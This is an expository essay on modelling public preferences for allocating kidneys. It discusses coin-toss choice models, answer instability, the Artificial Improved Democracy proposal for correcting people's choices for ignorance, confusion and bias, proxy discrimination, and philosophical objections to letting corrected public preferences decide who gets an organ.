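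In the model where people toss a coin because the patients are close, the score for choosing A is A's total minus B's, the score for choosing B is B's total minus A's, and the score for tossing a coin is a fixed number, the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, people would toss a coin 45% of the time if the patients were tied. If A led by 1, they would choose A 57% of the time, toss a coin 35% of the time and choose B 8% of the time. The other models change the score for a coin toss or for choosing a patient. For example, if people hate to turn away a patient with a strong claim, the score for a coin toss rises with the lower of the two patients' totals.

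The researchers fitted every model to half of each person's answers and tested it on the other half. This table covers the 106 people who tossed a coin at least once:

| Model | Number of people it predicted best |
|---|---|
| Toss a coin when the patients' totals are close | 29 |
| Toss a coin when both patients have strong claims | 22 |
| Toss a coin when the totals are far apart | 11 |
| Toss a coin when both patients have weak claims | 8 |
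| Toss a coin unless one patient is better on every feature | 0 |
| Neural network | 30 |
| Standard logistic model | 5 |
| Random guessing | 1 |

No explanation fits everyone. The neural network was the best model for more people than any other, but for the typical person it predicted much worse than the other models, probably because it had only 20 answers to learn from. Among the explanations of people's reasons, the two that did best were that people toss a coin when the patients' claims are nearly equal and that they do so when both claims are strong. It is hard to see why anyone would toss a coin only when one patient had a much stronger claim, and with so few answers per person, some of the 11 results that fit this pattern may be luck.

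McElfresh and colleagues also report that two of their models beat the standard logistic model among people who had to choose. Part of that advantage may come from the researchers' decision to limit every weight to between −1 and 1. The two models count the gap between the patients twice, once for A and once against B, so they can represent stronger preferences within the same limits.

The features' relative weights were similar across all the models, favouring younger patients, lighter drinkers and patients with more dependents. Allowing coin tosses therefore reveals more about when people think these features should decide than about which features they favour. A policy could use a lottery when patients differ only slightly. But some people toss a coin to avoid responsibility for the decision, so their answers are weaker evidence that they consider a lottery fair.

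### How people explain their choices

Interviews can reveal some of the reasons that choices alone don't show. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public about three pairs of patients, two of which came from Boerstler and colleagues' divisive cases. Those two pairs divided people again, with 14 of the 20 choosing patient A in one pair and 12 in the other.

In one of these pairs, patient A had a dependent and would gain ten years of life, while patient B had no dependents and would gain 20 years. One participant called the choice difficult, then chose B based on years of life alone. Another thought the advantages cancelled out and chose A, who had waited longer. A third chose A because ten years might let a child grow up before losing a parent, but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision".

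Other participants counted the features favouring each patient. One gave patient A three points, for dependents, years of life and weight, and patient B two, for working hours and waiting time, then checked that the most important features favoured A. Another usually prioritised people who had waited a long time, but would put someone with a year to live ahead of someone who had waited ten years and needed the kidney less. Half of the participants applied a threshold to a feature or otherwise adjusted its value before using it, for instance by counting dependents only as "some" or "none".

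During their interviews, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. One had said that the hours a patient could work shouldn't matter, but then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of some of their decisions, and several said they needed more information, which might change their answers.

Even careful people with settled values could answer the same question differently on different days if it leaves out information. A respondent who imagines a patient's dependents as toddlers on Monday and as teenagers on Thursday may change their choice. Researchers could test this by telling half of the participants the dependents' ages and checking whether their answers are more stable than those of the other half.

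These accounts are a further problem for additive models, in which every extra year or dependent counts the same. Replacing the weighted sum with if–then rules does not solve the problem. Cousins and colleagues fitted decision trees, which are series of if–then rules, to the choices of 55 of Boerstler and colleagues' participants. The trees predicted 83% of choices in one group and 79% in the other. The ordinary logistic model and Cousins and colleagues' later model, which adjusts each feature before adding up the points, both predicted 89% or 90%. The trees' lower accuracy is consistent with the interviews, in which people often used rules to simplify a decision and then weighed up whatever was left.

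The new model may have gained so little over the logistic one partly because no model can fully predict answers that vary from day to day. Cousins and colleagues also assume that a person's choices are consistent in certain ways, such as not depending on the order of the patients. They acknowledge that people are sometimes inconsistent in these ways, and ask whether their model captures how people decide or an idealised version of it. They leave it to later studies to find out whether participants would recognise the rules the model learned as their own.

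Thirteen participants thought an AI system could be useful in kidney allocation, for example to screen patients by criteria that people had set, or to reduce human bias. One hoped to feel less guilt by leaving the "cold math" to a computer. But 17 wanted cautious use with substantial human oversight, and many of them thought a person should make the final decision. They worried about errors, bias against marginalised groups and a lack of empathy. One participant objected that an AI system might not rank priorities as they would. This could be true even of a model that predicted most of that person's choices.

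Twenty interviews can show that people reason in these ways, but not how common each way is. All the participants lived in the United States and had volunteered for online interviews, so they may have been unusually comfortable with technology. Each judged only three pairs. They may have thought of some of their reasons after choosing, and several confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide.

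### Shifting choices with false feedback

Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether people's choices would change if they received a false description of their values. Participants answered 14 questions and then received a randomly assigned assessment of their moral views, which they were told came from an AI system or expert psychologists. They then chose between the kidney patients in each of 20 pairs.

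People told by the "AI" that they would care more about life expectancy then favoured patients with higher life expectancy. The effect was stronger when the assessments supposedly came from expert psychologists. Chan and colleagues call their results "some evidence" of influence, so they don't show that people will accept any description of themselves. But the assessment gave no information about the patients and no argument for valuing life expectancy, so it is hard to regard the shift as an improvement in anyone's judgement.

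Participants may have had no firm view about how much life expectancy should count, and used the assessment to form one. They may also have wanted to appear consistent with it. In either case, if researchers check a model by showing people their estimated weights and asking whether they agree, some people may agree because they have just seen the weights. A safer test would show some participants their own estimated weights and others a random set, without saying which is which, and compare how often each group agrees.

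### Do the errors cancel out?

One reply is that individual errors will cancel out because an allocation policy depends on the views of many people. This is partly right. Suppose 70% of people really favour the younger patient and everyone gives the wrong answer 14% of the time. In a large survey, about 64% will choose the younger patient, which is a smaller majority than the true one but still a majority for the same patient.

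That result depends on both sides making errors equally often. Suppose instead that 55% favour the older patient after weighing several features, and the other 45% simply favour whoever is younger. If the first group makes errors 20% of the time and the second 5% of the time, only 46% of answers will favour the older patient, and the minority view will win. These error rates are invented, but the first group could well make more errors, because *Moral Change or Noise?* found that people who used more features gave less stable answers.

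Errors also do not cancel out when they push many people the same way. If tired respondents all look only at years of life, a survey of 10,000 people will underestimate how much people value the other features just as much as a survey of 100. Feedback like that in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* would have the same effect if everyone received the same message. Researchers also cannot assume that undecided people will divide evenly when they have to choose, since most of those in McElfresh and colleagues' experiment apparently leaned towards the more popular patient.

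Boerstler and colleagues add that averaging across people doesn't help when modeling one person's values, as in a tool meant to advise a particular doctor. Researchers can instead ask that person the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. If someone gives their considered answer 86% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three answers will match it about 95% of the time. Repeating questions makes each survey longer and reduces only random errors.

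Researchers could also account for how stable each person's choices are. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) added a measure of stability to models that predicted a group's choices, using data from the Duke group's repeated surveys. With one method, accuracy rose from 91.5% to 91.7% in one dataset and hardly changed in the other. With a neural network, it fell from 87.0% to 86.3% in the second dataset. Giving less influence to people with less stable choices would also be hard to justify if some of them changed their choices because they were considering more features or still thinking about the problem.

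Stable answers can be wrong too. A respondent who mistakenly believes that no 65-year-old could survive a transplant operation may choose the younger patient in all ten sessions and have a stability of 100%.

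## How are raw choices corrected into idealised preferences?

A respondent who thinks that no 65-year-old could survive a transplant might choose differently if she saw the survival figures. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to predict such changes for everyone in a survey. Their model would then give people's idealised preferences, the choices they would make if informed, unconfused and unbiased.

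### Artificial Improved Democracy

They call their method Artificial Improved Democracy (AID). As in the hybrid approach, researchers gather and edit a list of features, survey the public on cases in which the features conflict, and fit a computer model to each person's answers. They then test the model's predictions on new cases and adjust it to correct common errors caused by ignorance, confusion and bias.

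The Duke group has carried out versions of the earlier steps for kidneys, but the corrections are much less developed. When Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg published the proposal in 2021, they called their ideas for these experiments rough and said they had not tested all of them.

They imagine a surgeon who gets a call at 3 a.m. and consults a model trained on hundreds of his earlier choices. The model would predict which patient he would pick if he were informed, unconfused and unbiased. If the prediction matched his choice, he could be more confident, and if it didn't, he would have a reason to reconsider or consult an ethics committee. But a match is only reassuring if the corrections work, because a model that reproduced his mistakes would also match his choice.

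Schaich Borg, another member of the Duke group, describes a similar tool, a "moral GPS", in *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence*. People would train and correct their own model when they were calm and had time to think, and the tool would later alert them when a decision departed from that model. Her slides describe the tool as still in development.

### Ideal observers as evidence

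AID draws on ideal observer theory, which Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg trace to the philosopher Roderick Firth's 1951 article "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer". They summarise it roughly as the view that we are justified in believing that an act is wrong if and only if ideal observers would disapprove of it and of other acts of the same kind. Their ideal observer is informed (free of ignorance and forgetfulness), rational (free of confusion and distorting emotions) and impartial (free of bias and prejudice).

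The method needs a list of features to determine what counts as "of the same kind". An observer who disapproved of killing a bald person but approved of killing a similar person with hair would be judging arbitrarily, because baldness makes no moral difference. Philosophers have argued for their own lists of features that do make a difference, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg use surveys instead.

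Some ideal observer theorists hold that an act is wrong because ideal observers would disapprove of it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg claim only that the disapproval is evidence that the act is wrong. Suppose a corrected model predicts that 95% of respondents would give the kidney to the younger patient, a 35-year-old. On their view, this prediction is evidence for that choice, as a blood test is evidence for a diagnosis, but the choice could still be wrong.

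The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it still needs a reason to think corrected judgements are more accurate. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that people already criticise one another's moral judgements as ignorant, confused or biased. A correction therefore holds people to standards they accept, even if they often fail to apply them to themselves. This is a good reason to think corrected choices are closer to what people value, but a weaker reason to think they are true, since someone can be consistent and well informed and still have bad values.

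AID produces a corrected model of each respondent rather than a single ideal observer. Two respondents who know everything about transplant survival may still disagree about how much three years of waiting should count.

### The Marshall hypothesis

The idea of predicting informed opinions comes from an argument about the death penalty. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), Justice Thurgood Marshall of the US Supreme Court wrote that Americans knew almost nothing about capital punishment and that fully informed people would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable". Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call this prediction the Marshall hypothesis and say that a 1976 study by Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar confirmed it.

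*Executing the Innocent* (Clarke, Lambert and Whitt, 2001) describes how Sarat and Vidmar questioned 181 randomly chosen residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, and gave each of them one of four essays. One essay attacked the claim that executions deter crime, another covered problems such as racial discrimination and botched executions, a third combined the two, and the fourth was on an unrelated subject. Support for the death penalty fell substantially after people read about it, but a majority did not come to oppose it. The experiment took an hour, which left no time for discussion.

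A 1981 study came closer to what Marshall predicted. Vidmar and Tony Dittenhoffer recruited 39 Canadian students and had the experimental group read a 3,500-word essay and further material, then discuss it. About half supported the death penalty at the start, but by the end 24% supported it and 71% opposed it. The study was very small, though, and longer courses have had weaker effects. *Knowledge and death penalty opinion* (1991) followed 190 students in Alabama who took a four-week class on the subject, and most still supported the death penalty afterwards. *The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition*, a more recent study of 122 students, found that those who knew more were more opposed. It also cites earlier evidence that opinions tend to drift back in the years after a course.

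The effect also depends on which facts people hear. Kennedy-Kollar and Mandery (2010), in *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and its Antithesis*, gave each of 187 undergraduates information either for or against the death penalty. People who had opposed it became less opposed, while supporters' views did not change significantly. Marshall had expected information to make people more opposed.

People's reasons for a view may affect which facts can change it. In the Alabama study, knowledge had little effect on people who supported the death penalty as retribution. However, *Can Information Change Public Opinion?* found that such people were no more resistant than others. Clarke and colleagues argue that supporters of retribution ought to care about wrongful convictions, because they believe in punishing the guilty. In a small pilot study, they gave participants a short text about innocent people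 sentenced to death. Most became somewhat less supportive of the death penalty, but few changed their views dramatically.

The facts people need in order to correct their choices about kidney patients are likely to depend on why they count a feature. Among the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed, those who saw past drinking as a risk to the new kidney would need to know how long transplants last in former drinkers. Those who held patients responsible for their drinking would need to know whether it had caused the kidney failure. If a survey gave everyone only the transplant figures, researchers might wrongly conclude that better information would not change the views of people concerned with responsibility.

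Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also apply the idea to patients' decisions about their own care. Cancer patients who join early drug trials often overestimate how much they will benefit. Some would join regardless, but others might change their minds if they understood the odds.

### Correcting for ignorance

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest two ways to measure the effect of ignorance. Researchers can test how much respondents know, or they can give different respondents different amounts of information, from none to a lot. Testing is easier, but people who know more may differ in other ways. A respondent may know the survival figures for older patients because her father had a transplant, and she may favour older patients for the same reason. Assigning the information at random avoids this problem.

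Suppose a survey asks people to choose between the 35-year-old and the 65-year-old, who has waited three years longer. The younger patient is chosen by 80% of people who receive no further information, but by only 60% of those who learn how many 65-year-olds survive the operation and how long they usually live afterwards. In a logistic model, the younger patient's lead is the logarithm of the odds of being chosen, which is ln(80 ÷ 20) = 1.39 without the information and ln(60 ÷ 40) = 0.41 with it. The corrected model would use 0.41 for everyone, including people who never saw the figures.

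This corrects the group's choices but not necessarily any one person's. The 20-point drop could mean that 20% of people would switch to the older patient, or that 30% would switch to the older patient and 10% to the younger. Since AID models individuals, researchers would need to ask the same people before and after giving them the information, or assume that each person would react as similar people did.

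If researchers ask people twice, some will change their answers even if they have learned nothing new, as Boerstler and colleagues found. The experiment therefore needs a comparison group who answer twice without being given new information. Researchers could then test the correction by predicting how new respondents will choose once informed, informing them, and counting how many predictions were right.

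False feedback can also change people's choices, so Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count a new choice as an improvement only if the information that prompted it is relevant and the respondent sees it as relevant.

In an experiment on another scarce resource, information had a large effect on people's choices. *Providing laypeople with results from dynamic infectious disease modelling studies* asked 878 people to choose between schemes for allocating prevention and treatment for an unnamed sexually transmitted infection. Those who were told how a disease model predicted each scheme would affect population mortality were substantially more likely to choose the scheme that minimised overall harm. Varying the disease's severity had no effect on people's choices.

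Many of these people may have wanted to minimise harm from the start and not known which scheme would do it. But seeing mortality predictions beside each scheme may also have made them think they were supposed to care about mortality. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could show other participants equally detailed predictions about something else, such as how equally each scheme treats different groups. The experiment also concerned schemes for a whole population, and people may respond differently when they have to turn away a particular patient.

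### Informing people through discussion

Researchers can also inform a small group and ask them what they would choose, instead of predicting it. A citizens' jury usually brings together 25 to 35 people to hear from experts, discuss an issue and make recommendations. Supporters regard the result as what the wider public would recommend if it had the same opportunity, according to *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* (2026). This is close to the aim of AID, but it relies on a few dozen people to represent everyone else, rather than on a statistical model.

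*Assessing the Quality of an Online Democratic Deliberation* (Calderon Ramirez, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) reports on 47 people in Quebec and Ontario who discussed who should get critical care in an extreme pandemic. They spent one day learning from doctors, ethicists and other experts, and met again a week later for a day of discussion. In a questionnaire sent about two weeks afterwards, about four in five said they had changed their view of at least one criterion or value. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the count includes people who reported only a little change and the questionnaire relied on participants' memory of their earlier views.

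Surveying people before and after a discussion avoids relying on their memory. *Eliciting patient views on the allocation of limited healthcare resources* surveyed 30 US veterans before and after they spent a day discussing how to allocate scarce treatment for hepatitis C. They ended up favouring a modified policy of treating the sickest first. But comparing the two surveys can't show whether people responded to the facts, to other people's arguments or to pressure from the group.

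Two workshops run by South Korea's national health insurer came closer to separating these influences. *A Critical Assessment of the Two Previous Public Deliberation Workshops* (2026) describes how 30 members of the public answered questions before and after a two-hour information session, and again after a two-hour debate. The difference between the first two surveys mainly reflects the information, and the difference between the last two mainly reflects the debate. For AID, the first difference would be the better measure of ignorance, if the presenters did not favour one side.

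Researchers also need to check that people have learned something. *Mammography screening* (2025) reports on a Danish project about whether to continue a screening programme. The project tested participants' knowledge with 13 questions and measured whether they could form an opinion and whether their opinions were stable and consistent. A similar knowledge test in a kidney survey would show whether people who kept their original choice had understood the survival figures or ignored them.

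### Correcting for confusion

To measure confusion, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would vary how much respondents have to consider at once. Some would see pairs of patients who differ in three features, and others would see pairs who differ in six or nine. Researchers could also ask people to choose among many patients instead of two. Suppose a respondent gives past drinking heavy weight when the patients differ in nine features but little weight when they differ in three. She may be focusing on one vivid fact because she can't keep track of the others. The corrected model would then use the lower weight.

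They admit that it is hard to tell confusion from a reasonable response to context. For example, past drinking might matter more to a respondent once she knows that the patient has been missing dialysis appointments. Researchers could reduce this doubt by adding facts that are the same for both patients and that respondents consider irrelevant. Such facts give respondents no reason to change their choice, so if they do change it, confusion is a more likely explanation.

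Researchers should also compare the ratios between weights instead of the weights themselves, because confused people make more errors and errors shrink every weight. Suppose a year of life gained is worth half a year of waiting when patients are described by three features, but two years when they are described by nine. The longer descriptions have then changed the trade-off. If the weights shrink but their ratios stay the same, people have become less consistent but kept the same priorities.

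The Duke group's existing surveys cannot replace this experiment. McElfresh and colleagues described patients by three features and a later study used eight, but the two studies also differed in which features they used and whom they recruited.

Correcting for confusion can conflict with correcting for ignorance. Giving people more facts informs them but may also confuse them, while showing them fewer features may hide something they consider important. One compromise would be to introduce the features a few at a time, let people look back at them, and let them revise their choice at the end.

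Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would treat the effects of wording and order similarly. If researchers know how each version of a question shifts people's choices, they can estimate what someone who had seen both versions would choose. Mistakes about probability are harder to correct. Suppose a respondent prefers to help a patient who will certainly gain ten years over one with an even chance of gaining 25 years or none. The second patient would gain more on average, 12.5 years, so the respondent may have miscalculated, or she may reasonably dislike the gamble. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to correct a miscalculation but respect a dislike of gambling, so researchers would need to find out why she made the choice.

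Strong emotions can also distort judgement, and some evidence suggests that discussion helps people manage them. In *The Dutch Citizen Forum on Public Reimbursement of Healthcare*, three participants said they had learned to balance emotion and reason better. One of them had become better able to justify refusing to fund a treatment, despite feeling guilty at first. Participants also came to doubt that ordinary surveys were a suitable basis for such decisions. These are self-reports, so they do not show that the new views were less distorted, and guilt about refusing treatment may be a sign that something important is at stake.

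### Three ways to remove a rejected feature

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call a judgement biased if it results from a cognitive bias or from a feature that should not affect it, such as race, religion or wealth. They identify such features largely from what respondents say should not count. This works best when a person rejects a feature that her own choices depend on. But if she sincerely thinks the feature should count and the majority disagrees, removing it from her model imposes other people's moral judgement on her.

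Skorburg and colleagues propose making a model ignore rejected features. There are several ways to do this, and they can give different results because some permitted features are proxies, meaning that they carry information about an excluded feature. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, define a proxy as a part of a model that is closely correlated with a protected trait and influences the model's results.

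Suppose respondents say that a trait should not count, but it has a weight of −0.5 in their choices. The trait is present in 80% of patients from district A and 20% from district B. Respondents do not care about the district itself, and the hypothetical patients in the survey have the trait as often as real patients do.

If researchers show people the trait but leave it out of the model, the model can only capture the trait's effect through the district. Patients from district A lose an average of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 because of the trait, and patients from district B lose 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. By linear approximation, the model gives living in district A a weight of about −0.3 (a logistic model would give −0.296). The model then predicts that about 43% of people would choose a patient from district A over an otherwise identical patient from district B.

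This preserves the bias and also takes 0.3 from the fifth of patients in district A who do not have the trait. The model would rank them below patients from district B who do have it.

If researchers include both the trait and the district, the model can attribute the effect to the trait, giving the trait a weight of −0.5 and the district a weight of 0. When the researchers then set the trait's weight to 0, neither feature affects the model's output.

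They could also hide the trait from respondents. The result then depends on what people infer from the district:

| Method | What respondents see | What the model includes | Weight of living in district A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the trait, and respondents infer nothing from the district | District | District | 0 |
| Hide the trait, and respondents correctly guess how common it is | District | District | About −0.3 |
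| Hide the trait, and respondents assume that everyone in A and nobody in B has it | District | District | −0.5 |
| Show the trait but leave it out of the model | Trait and district | District | About −0.3 |
| Estimate the trait's effect, then set it to zero | Trait and district | Trait and district | 0 |

Hiding the trait prevents respondents from reacting to it directly. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, but they recognise that postcodes and other facts can still reveal the trait indirectly. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) says that removing a protected trait from a model's data is ineffective for the same reason. Several features together can reveal a trait even when none does so alone.

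Researchers could avoid the problem of leaving out the trait by randomly giving it to half of the survey's hypothetical patients from each district. A patient's district would then carry no information about the trait, so a model without the trait would give the district a weight of 0. Researchers can't do this with records of real decisions, in which patients' features occur together as they do in the population.

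Deleting the district as well would remove this proxy, but it might also remove something people legitimately care about. Suppose respondents give district A a further weight of −0.2 because it is far from the hospital and the kidney might deteriorate on the way. If researchers include both features and then set only the trait's weight to zero, they keep the −0.2. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes a method of this kind for models that set prices or decide who is eligible for something. The method removes proxy effects and predicts more accurately than a model that excludes the contentious variables.

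Their approach estimates the model with the prohibited trait included, then averages its predictions over the trait so that no person's own trait affects the result. In the kidney example, if half of all patients have the trait, everyone loses 0.25. This loss cancels out when any two patients are compared, so the result is the same as setting the trait's weight to zero. The two approaches can differ if the trait interacts with other features, because setting the trait to zero would then treat everyone as though they lacked it.

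Neither approach works if respondents conceal their bias. Someone who sees a patient's race on the screen may try to appear fair, but penalise the patient's district instead. The model would then show no effect of race, so setting the weight on race to zero would not remove the bias.

### Why detecting bias requires data on the trait

To compare how a rule treats patients with and without a trait, researchers have to know which patients have it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg therefore accept that the system as a whole must include information about traits such as race. Researchers use this information to estimate the bias and check that the correction has worked, but the final rule does not use it to rank patients. For a survey, researchers only have to assign the trait to hypothetical patients, but to check a rule in practice they need data on real ones.

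Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest comparing the chances that a black patient and a white patient will get a kidney, "other features being equal". The result depends heavily on which features researchers hold equal. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, describe two ways such comparisons go wrong. Researchers may find bias where there is none if they fail to adjust for a relevant difference, such as medical urgency. They may also hide real bias by adjusting for a feature that is not a legitimate reason for the decision.

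The model that leaves out the trait shows how the second mistake can happen. It gives patients from district A the same score whether or not they have the trait, so researchers who compared only patients from the same district would conclude there was no bias. But if the districts are the same size, 80% of patients with the trait live in district A, so patients with the trait lose 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 on average, while those without it lose 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The gap of 0.18 is more than a third of the original bias, and researchers would find it only by comparing patients across districts.

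Data on the trait still can't show that its influence is a bias. Ferrara, Bonchi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-aware ranking from pairwise comparisons*, extended the Bradley–Terry model by giving each evaluator a bias for or against a group. In this model, an evaluator sees each option's true score, plus their own bias if the option belongs to the group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) presents it as an advantage that the method treats all groups alike and needs no list of protected ones.

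Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) proved in *BA-DPO* that, in this kind of model, people's choices can show how their biases differ but not how large a bias they all share. Suppose one respondent gives the trait a weight of −0.3 and another gives it −0.7. Their choices show that the second respondent penalises the trait by 0.4 more than the first. But they would make the same choices if the trait should count for nothing and their biases were −0.3 and −0.7, or if it should count for −0.5 and their biases were +0.2 and −0.2. Researchers have to decide between these explanations on other grounds, which in AID are mainly what people say should count.

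*BA-DPO* also tested whether estimating a bias and setting it aside works in practice, using language models that learn from people's choices between two answers. In one test, simulated judges favoured answers signed with names associated with a particular gender or race. Ordinary training raised a model's probability of using the favoured kind of name from 0.5 to 0.96, and the corrected training removed 81% to 95% of that increase. With real judges who preferred longer answers, the corrected training removed only about half of the increase in length.

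The method works only for biases that researchers have thought to include. When Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi included only one of the two planted biases, the correction removed only part of that bias and left the other in the model. The correction could fail in the same way for a kidney survey that recorded patients' race but not their wealth, if respondents were biased against both black and poor patients.

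## Why should corrected public preferences decide who gets an organ?

Suppose every correction worked, and a model could predict whom each respondent would choose if informed, unconfused and unbiased. A 65-year-old passed over for a kidney in favor of a 35-year-old because of those predictions could still ask why other people's preferences should decide who gets it. Being well informed and consistent does not by itself give someone authority over a stranger's treatment.

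### The case for corrected preferences

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue mainly that correction holds people to their own standards. They compare it to linguists' distinction between competence and performance. Tired speakers make grammatical slips that they would recognise as slips, so a linguist doesn't treat every slip as part of their language. A respondent who overestimated the risk of surgery for older patients would probably also disown the choice she based on that estimate, so a hospital that followed her uncorrected answer would be acting on her mistake instead of her values.

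Corrected preferences may also provide evidence where moral theories conflict, which matters because hospitals cannot wait for philosophers to agree. Philosophers already test theories against their own intuitions about cases. In *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) suggest using the public's intuitions too, a process called collective reflective equilibrium. Researchers look for principles that fit the public's judgements, and when the two clash, they revise the principles or set aside some judgements.

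Condorcet's jury theorem gives some support to trusting large groups, as Persad (2017) notes in *Public Preferences About Fairness and the Ethics of Allocating Scarce Medical Interventions*. If 1,001 people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. But if each has a 45% chance, the majority will be wrong about 99.9% of the time. Correcting factual errors might move people from 45% to 55%, but nobody can measure their accuracy about who ought to get a kidney without already knowing the answer. The theorem also assumes that people judge independently, and people who grew up with the same prejudices do not.

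A third argument is that those who set a public rule should answer to the public for it. Persad describes the philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason, which requires officials to justify rules about basic justice with reasons that others can reasonably accept. If a hospital published its weights and where they came from, the 65-year-old could see how much waiting had counted and argue that it should count more. Persad also makes a practical point, that excluding some patients entirely could provoke a backlash from their families that makes the policy less effective, even if the exclusion were morally best.

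However, the older patient could not be expected to accept "most people chose the younger patient" as a reason, but might be expected to accept "the younger patient has had less of a life." The argument from answerability therefore supports surveys that collect people's reasons along with their choices.

### From what people think to what ought to be done

Persad gives two arguments against treating the popular answer as the right one. First, if majority opinion made a policy right, then denying scarce medical care to enslaved people would have been right wherever most people approved of it, and abandoning that view would not have been progress. Second, people don't answer moral questions by looking up what others think. A respondent who is unsure which patient to choose would learn nothing from hearing that the right choice is whichever one the survey finds most popular.

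In *Preferences as fairness judgments*, a review of how health economists use preference surveys, Rogowski and John (2024) explain that a further premise must connect the survey to the decision. "Most informed people would choose the younger patient" does not imply "the hospital should choose the younger patient". The second claim would follow from the first if hospitals ought to satisfy as many preferences as possible, or to follow rules that everyone affected could agree to. Each premise needs its own defence, which no survey can provide.

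Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg take ideal observers' judgements as evidence of what is right, so they need some reason to think the evidence is good. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) discusses an analogy from the philosopher David Enoch. It makes sense to change the battery in a slow watch because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, the watch would always be right and nobody would have a reason to fix it. Enoch concludes that correcting people's responses makes sense only if those responses are supposed to track something independent of them.

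Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg can accept this conclusion, because they treat corrected judgements only as evidence. But we know that a new battery helps a watch because we can compare the watch with other clocks. Similarly, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues note that programs can outperform radiologists at detecting lung cancer in early scans because the programs learn from cases in which later information confirmed the diagnosis. A system that learns only from an ethics committee's verdicts can at best reproduce them. Correcting a survey for ignorance should remove some factual errors, but no later test can confirm the weights that remain.

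Sobel thinks that correcting preferences can be worthwhile even without an independent truth. Someone who wants to know which ice cream she likes best should clear her palate between flavours to find out what each one is really like. This is a good reply when the question is what would be good for the person choosing. It is less helpful when a respondent chooses between two strangers, because she could know exactly what each patient's life would be like and still not know whose claim is stronger.

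The best remaining reply is that public judgements can be useful evidence without being decisive. Persad suggests that an unpopular position deserves extra scrutiny, and that people's reasons can help develop arguments for a policy. He quotes the philosopher Frances Kamm, who believes that one person analysing her own judgements accomplishes much more than a survey of everyone's. Kamm may be right about how to discover a principle, but a philosopher's intuitions may also reflect her age, profession or country, and a survey can show her that other people don't share them.

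### Is past heavy drinking a reason or a bias?

Researchers must decide that a patient feature should not count before they can call its influence on people's choices a bias, so they cannot learn from the correction that it should not count.

This circularity does little harm with race, because almost everyone rejects race as a criterion and there are strong independent arguments for rejecting it. Past heavy drinking is a harder case, because people disagree about whether it should count. In the earlier example, the younger patient gets 60% of choices if researchers call the weight on drinking a bias and remove it, but 40% if they call it a value and keep it, so their choice of label decides who gets the kidney.

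Skorburg and colleagues propose removing only the features that a consensus rejects. A patient's drinking would then still count, since most people in the Duke group's survey said it should. But a majority can share a prejudice, and knowing that most people disagree would not reassure a patient who regards addiction as an illness.

A better reply is to let each respondent choose the label and have researchers test her reasons. They could tell her that the drinking did not cause the patient's kidney failure and would not affect the new kidney. Suppose the weight on drinking then falls from −0.8 to −0.3. Most of the original weight came from beliefs about cause and prognosis that were false in this case. The younger patient would again be chosen more often, about 52% of the time.

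Researchers could next ask respondents to compare a patient whose drinking did damage the kidneys with one who lost kidney function after a reckless motorcycle accident. A respondent who penalises only the drinker has to explain the difference or give up the penalty. This tests consistency without assuming that either patient is blameless. But a respondent who penalises both equally would pass. People disagree morally about whether to hold sick people responsible for past risks, and calling her view biased would only restate one side of that disagreement.

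Correcting for ignorance involves some of the same judgements. Researchers have to decide which facts are relevant enough to show people. For example, they have to decide whether to explain how addiction affects self-control. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) quotes critics who call the idea of complete information "inescapably normative". Researchers can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by letting people with opposing views choose the facts together.

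### Is there one answer to what an informed person would choose?

Some philosophers define what is good for a person as what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued in the mid-1990s that this definition fails, and Sobel called the approach unworkable in the abstract of *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994).

Their objection starts from the claim that some lives can be fully understood only from the inside. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's article, contrasts choosing between ice creams with choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of obtuseness. Eating one ice cream does not change a person's tastes, but to appreciate either life she would have to become a particular kind of person. Someone who could fully appreciate both might have no settled character from which to prefer one. Shemmer (2011)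 summarises the problem in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* by saying that a fully informed person would have to occupy conflicting points of view at once.

Sobel considers whether someone could live each life, forgetting the previous one each time, and then recover all the memories at the end. crazy88, who co-wrote an essay on a related proposal for guiding AI systems, describes two difficulties. Someone who remembers every life may see each one so differently from how she saw it while living it that she can no longer judge them properly. Her views would also change over time, so different informed versions of her would give different advice, with no obvious reason to prefer one.

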